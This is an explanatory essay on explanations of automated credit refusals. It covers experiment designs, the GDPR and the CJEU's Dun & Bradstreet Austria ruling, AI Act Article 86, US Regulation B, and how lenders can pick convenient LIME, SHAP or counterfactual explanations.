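To test whether people spot errors in their own cases, researchers need participants who know the facts. They could ask people to fill in a mock application with their real details, change one detail in half of the records, and tell everyone about the change afterwards. Some participants would see only the reasons for the refusal, and others would also see the data behind them. Suppose 20 of 100 people with an altered record dispute it when they see only the reasons, and 70 of 100 do when they also see the data. The researchers would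 still need to check how many people with correct records object after seeing the data. If 15 of 100 do, the data helped people find errors, but if 65 of 100 do, it mostly made people suspicious.

A test of whether an explanation helps people contest a decision has to include the person who hears the appeal. Researchers could prepare some loan refusals that are sound and others that rest on a false fact or break the lender's policy. Participants would write appeals, and complaints staff who don't know which explanation each participant saw would rule on them. A good explanation raises the share of wrong refusals that staff overturn without raising the share of sound refusals they overturn. An independent expert should also grade the appeals, because a good appeal can fail if the staff ignore it.

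Some grounds for appeal will not come up in such a test, however good the explanation is. An applicant cannot tell from one refusal that the bank approves fewer people from a particular district, because finding that out requires many people's results.

Testing advice on what to do next takes months of follow-up. Suppose a bank randomly gives advice to 100 of 200 refused applicants. A year later, 35 of the 100 have followed the advice, and the bank has approved 25 of those 35 and none of the other 65. It has also approved 15 of the 100 who got no advice. The advice therefore helped about 10 people in 100, although rerunning the model as if everyone had followed it would have shown that it worked for all of them.

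Advice can also go out of date when a bank replaces its model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of model on a German credit dataset in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They used one model to generate a varied set of counterfactuals for a typical person, and fewer than half of them also worked with the other. A researcher should also check whether the people who got loans by following the advice repaid them, because changing an input can change the model's decision without making the borrower more likely to repay.

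### Evidence from affected people

Researchers have rarely run such tests on people with something at stake. The most recent studies cover similar subjects but use different designs. In the 2025 loan experiment by He and colleagues, participants judged strangers' applications, so they had no file of their own to check for mistakes. The laypeople who read XstrAI's patient texts in 2026 only rated them.

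In the study of loan plans that Kenny and colleagues adapted for language models, people were reluctant to make bigger changes, which is a reason to doubt that many would act on advice to raise their income by a quarter. But they only said whether they would follow a plan, and might act differently.

### The European right to an explanation

An Austrian court case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by a firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

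The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where the regulation allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a 2023 ruling extended these rules to credit scores on which another company "draws strongly" in deciding whether to offer a contract. The rules therefore cover the credit agency that produces such a score, even though another company, such as a phone company, makes the final decision.

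The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from having to say more. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her also suggested her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the law. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, considered the company's duty fulfilled, although CK had received nothing more.

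CK sued again, and the new court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed the data used, the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also added a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

The Austrian court then put its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise form that she could understand. A company must provide this explanation even if its model is complex, and sending someone a formula or a description of every step does not fulfil the duty. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal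 data would have changed the result.

The ruling sets two standards, faithfulness and comprehension. The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, because they rule out a plausible explanation of some other calculation, which is what CK seems to have received. For comprehension, the judgment requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should understand how the company used that data.

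The CJEU also said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision. A counterfactual may not achieve this. In the loan example, an applicant who reads the statement about a $53,000 income learns how different data would have changed the result, but not that the data includes a false entry about a missed payment. The applicant can get that entry through a separate part of the same GDPR article, which gives people access to their data so they can check it. A realistic test of the European rules should therefore show participants both the explanation and the data.

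### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that a company or public body bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right can apply even when a loan officer has the final say. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so where the GDPR gives people this right, the GDPR applies instead.

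Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but not this one. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, the delay covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

However, the right may help few people yet. The postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and these do not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Even then, the amended Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.) Read literally, this limit could leave out every credit model that a private bank uses today. An applicant refused credit in December 2026 has a stronger legal basis under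 the GDPR.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the right to go beyond its current wording. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that an explanation should let people recognise a breach of the law, such as a lack of human oversight, and then complain to a supervisory authority. It warns that without official guidelines the right could become a formality. There are also practical obstacles to complaining. In the summer of 2026, several member states had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for supervising some AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

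### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders must explain credit refusals whether or not they use AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. For a complete application, the lender generally has 30 days to send the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes the same deadline for some incomplete applications.

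A lender must give its principal reasons. Under Regulation B, as quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation but discourages giving more than four. The reasons must also accurately describe what the lender considered, according to a CFPB circular reproduced by Compliance Alliance.

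In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew an earlier circular on how these duties apply to complex algorithms, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the regulator's advice but not the duty to give reasons.

In the loan example, "missed payment" and "income too low for your debts" would probably be specific enough. Neither would tell the applicant how much income would have been enough, since the duty is only to give reasons for the refusal.

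| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What the person should learn | A question that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Applies to automated decisions with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Which of your details did the company use, and how? |
| AI Act, Article 86 | In application since 2 August 2026, perhaps for few systems so far | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | What did the AI system contribute, and what did the decision depend on? |
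| Regulation B | Applies to refusals of credit | The specific, principal reasons | Why did the lender refuse you? |

None of these rules requires companies to ask anyone such questions, or sets the share of readers who must answer correctly. The expert in CK's case worked out what the company should disclose, but no one measured what CK or other customers would understand from it. A regulator could add a test fairly cheaply by asking a sample of refused applicants the question in the last column and comparing their answers with the lender's records. The regulator would also need to check the records against the model, because applicants can understand an explanation perfectly even when it is false.

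### When the giver and the receiver want different things

Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. A bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial context, because the bank wants a decision that nobody can contest and the applicant may use the explanation against the bank. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations produced after the fact, such as LIME scores, SHAP scores and counterfactuals, cannot serve their legal purpose in adversarial contexts.

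On one view, an explanation helps someone contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true. Courts expect a witness to report what happened, but a complicated model has no single true reason for an output that an explanation could report. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods each describe something real about the model, so a bank can choose whichever explanation suits it without lying.

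The bank makes at least four choices that affect the explanation:

- **The method.** Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's result from one model of income, and the methods disagreed on which input features mattered most.
- **The settings.** A counterfactual method needs a definition of a "small" change, and different definitions favour different advice. On the German credit data, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
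- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of cases, yet their SHAP scores could differ even for a person on whom they agreed.
- **The comparison group.** SHAP needs a set of people to compare the applicant with, and whoever picks the set can move the blame from one feature to another.

In the loan example, the SHAP score for the applicant's income depends on the comparison group. The score is −8 when the bank compares the applicant with all applicants, who earn $50,000 on average, but +4 when it compares them only with people from the same district, who earn $38,000 on average. The bank could therefore truthfully report either that income counted against the applicant or that it counted in their favour.

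A long relationship can keep people honest, because someone who gives false reasons will eventually lose the other person's trust. But Bordt and colleagues point out that a refused applicant often deals with the bank only once, so the bank risks little by giving false reasons.

Explanation methods also often disagree when nobody is trying to mislead. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed ran into such disagreement in their daily work. LIME and TreeInterpreter also disagreed widely in the first fraud study. An applicant who receives a single explanation will not know that another method would have given a different one.

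Bordt and colleagues show that firms have room to choose their explanations, but did not study whether firms take advantage of it. Their argument is also stronger against feature scores than against counterfactuals. No experiment on the model can settle whether income "really" contributed −8 or +4, but anyone with access to the model can check whether an income of $53,000 would have been enough. A bank can still pick an unhelpful counterfactual from the hundred available, which is a serious weakness, but less serious than being able to say almost anything with feature scores.

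### Gaming and trade secrets

Firms also have legitimate reasons to withhold details of their decisions. An applicant who learns that each $1,000 of debt lowers their score by two points could borrow $4,000 from a relative, pay off that much debt for a week and gain eight points without becoming a safer borrower. The features that are easiest to fake are often the ones people can change, so the most useful advice can also be the easiest to abuse. A missed payment is hard to fake, so the bank has little reason to hide that it counted against the applicant. Banks could prevent some gaming by checking debts over several months instead of on one day. They could then track repayment to see whether people who followed the advice had become safer borrowers.

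Even a few explanations can reveal a formula. In the loan example, earning an extra $11,000 has the same effect as earning an extra $3,000 and clearing $4,000 of debt. Clearing the debt is therefore worth $8,000 of income, so anyone who sees both explanations can work out that debt counts twice as much as income. A competitor who collected many such letters could reconstruct a simple scoring formula.

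In CK's case, the CJEU rejected secrecy as a reason for refusing all information and ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access where trade secrets were at risk. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This procedure protects a formula from competitors while letting someone outside the company examine it. But it requires a dispute, and CK's, over a €10 phone contract, had already continued for more than five years after her first court victory.

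### Fixed methods, outside examiners and readable models

A regulator could require firms to use one explanation method, with prescribed settings and a prescribed comparison group. The choice of method would be somewhat arbitrary, as Bordt and colleagues would object, since nothing makes it the correct one. But the rule would stop a bank from trying ten methods and sending the most convenient result, and it would make refusals from different banks easier to compare. The bank could still choose between equally accurate models that produce different explanations.

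A more technical answer is to train models on which explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of the training goal, so a developer can control how much the explanations differ. This might reduce confusion among developers, but it helps an applicant less, because the bank still does the training and two methods can agree on an explanation the applicant cannot use.

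Bordt and colleagues put more hope in outside examiners, but want them to ignore the bank's explanations. An examiner has to be able to submit cases and see the results even to check that an explanation matches the model. With that access, the examiner can look for discrimination directly, for instance by comparing approval rates across groups on data they choose. Full access to the code and training data would allow more tests and expose deliberate manipulation of the explanations, though it still would not identify a single correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues admit that researchers do not yet know everything an examiner could establish with either kind of access.

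Explanations are still useful when an examiner can query the model. An examiner might find that a bank treats every group fairly and never notice that one applicant's file contains a payment wrongly marked as missed. The applicant is the person most likely to catch that error, but needs to see the entry and know that it affected the decision. Examiners are better placed to find patterns across many people, so applicants need both explanations and examiners.

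The remaining reply, Rudin's, is to use a model that people can read. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested them when the two sides had opposed interests. The bank in the loan example already has a readable model, with three features and whole-number weights, but it could still choose which of three counterfactuals to give and which of two accounts of the role of income. Readability helps if the bank also shows the applicant the table of points. The applicant could then redo the sum, see that the missed payment lowered the score by 15 points, and compare every way of reaching 30. The CJEU's ruling would still require a plain explanation beside the table, and a bank worried about gaming would be reluctant to publish the table.
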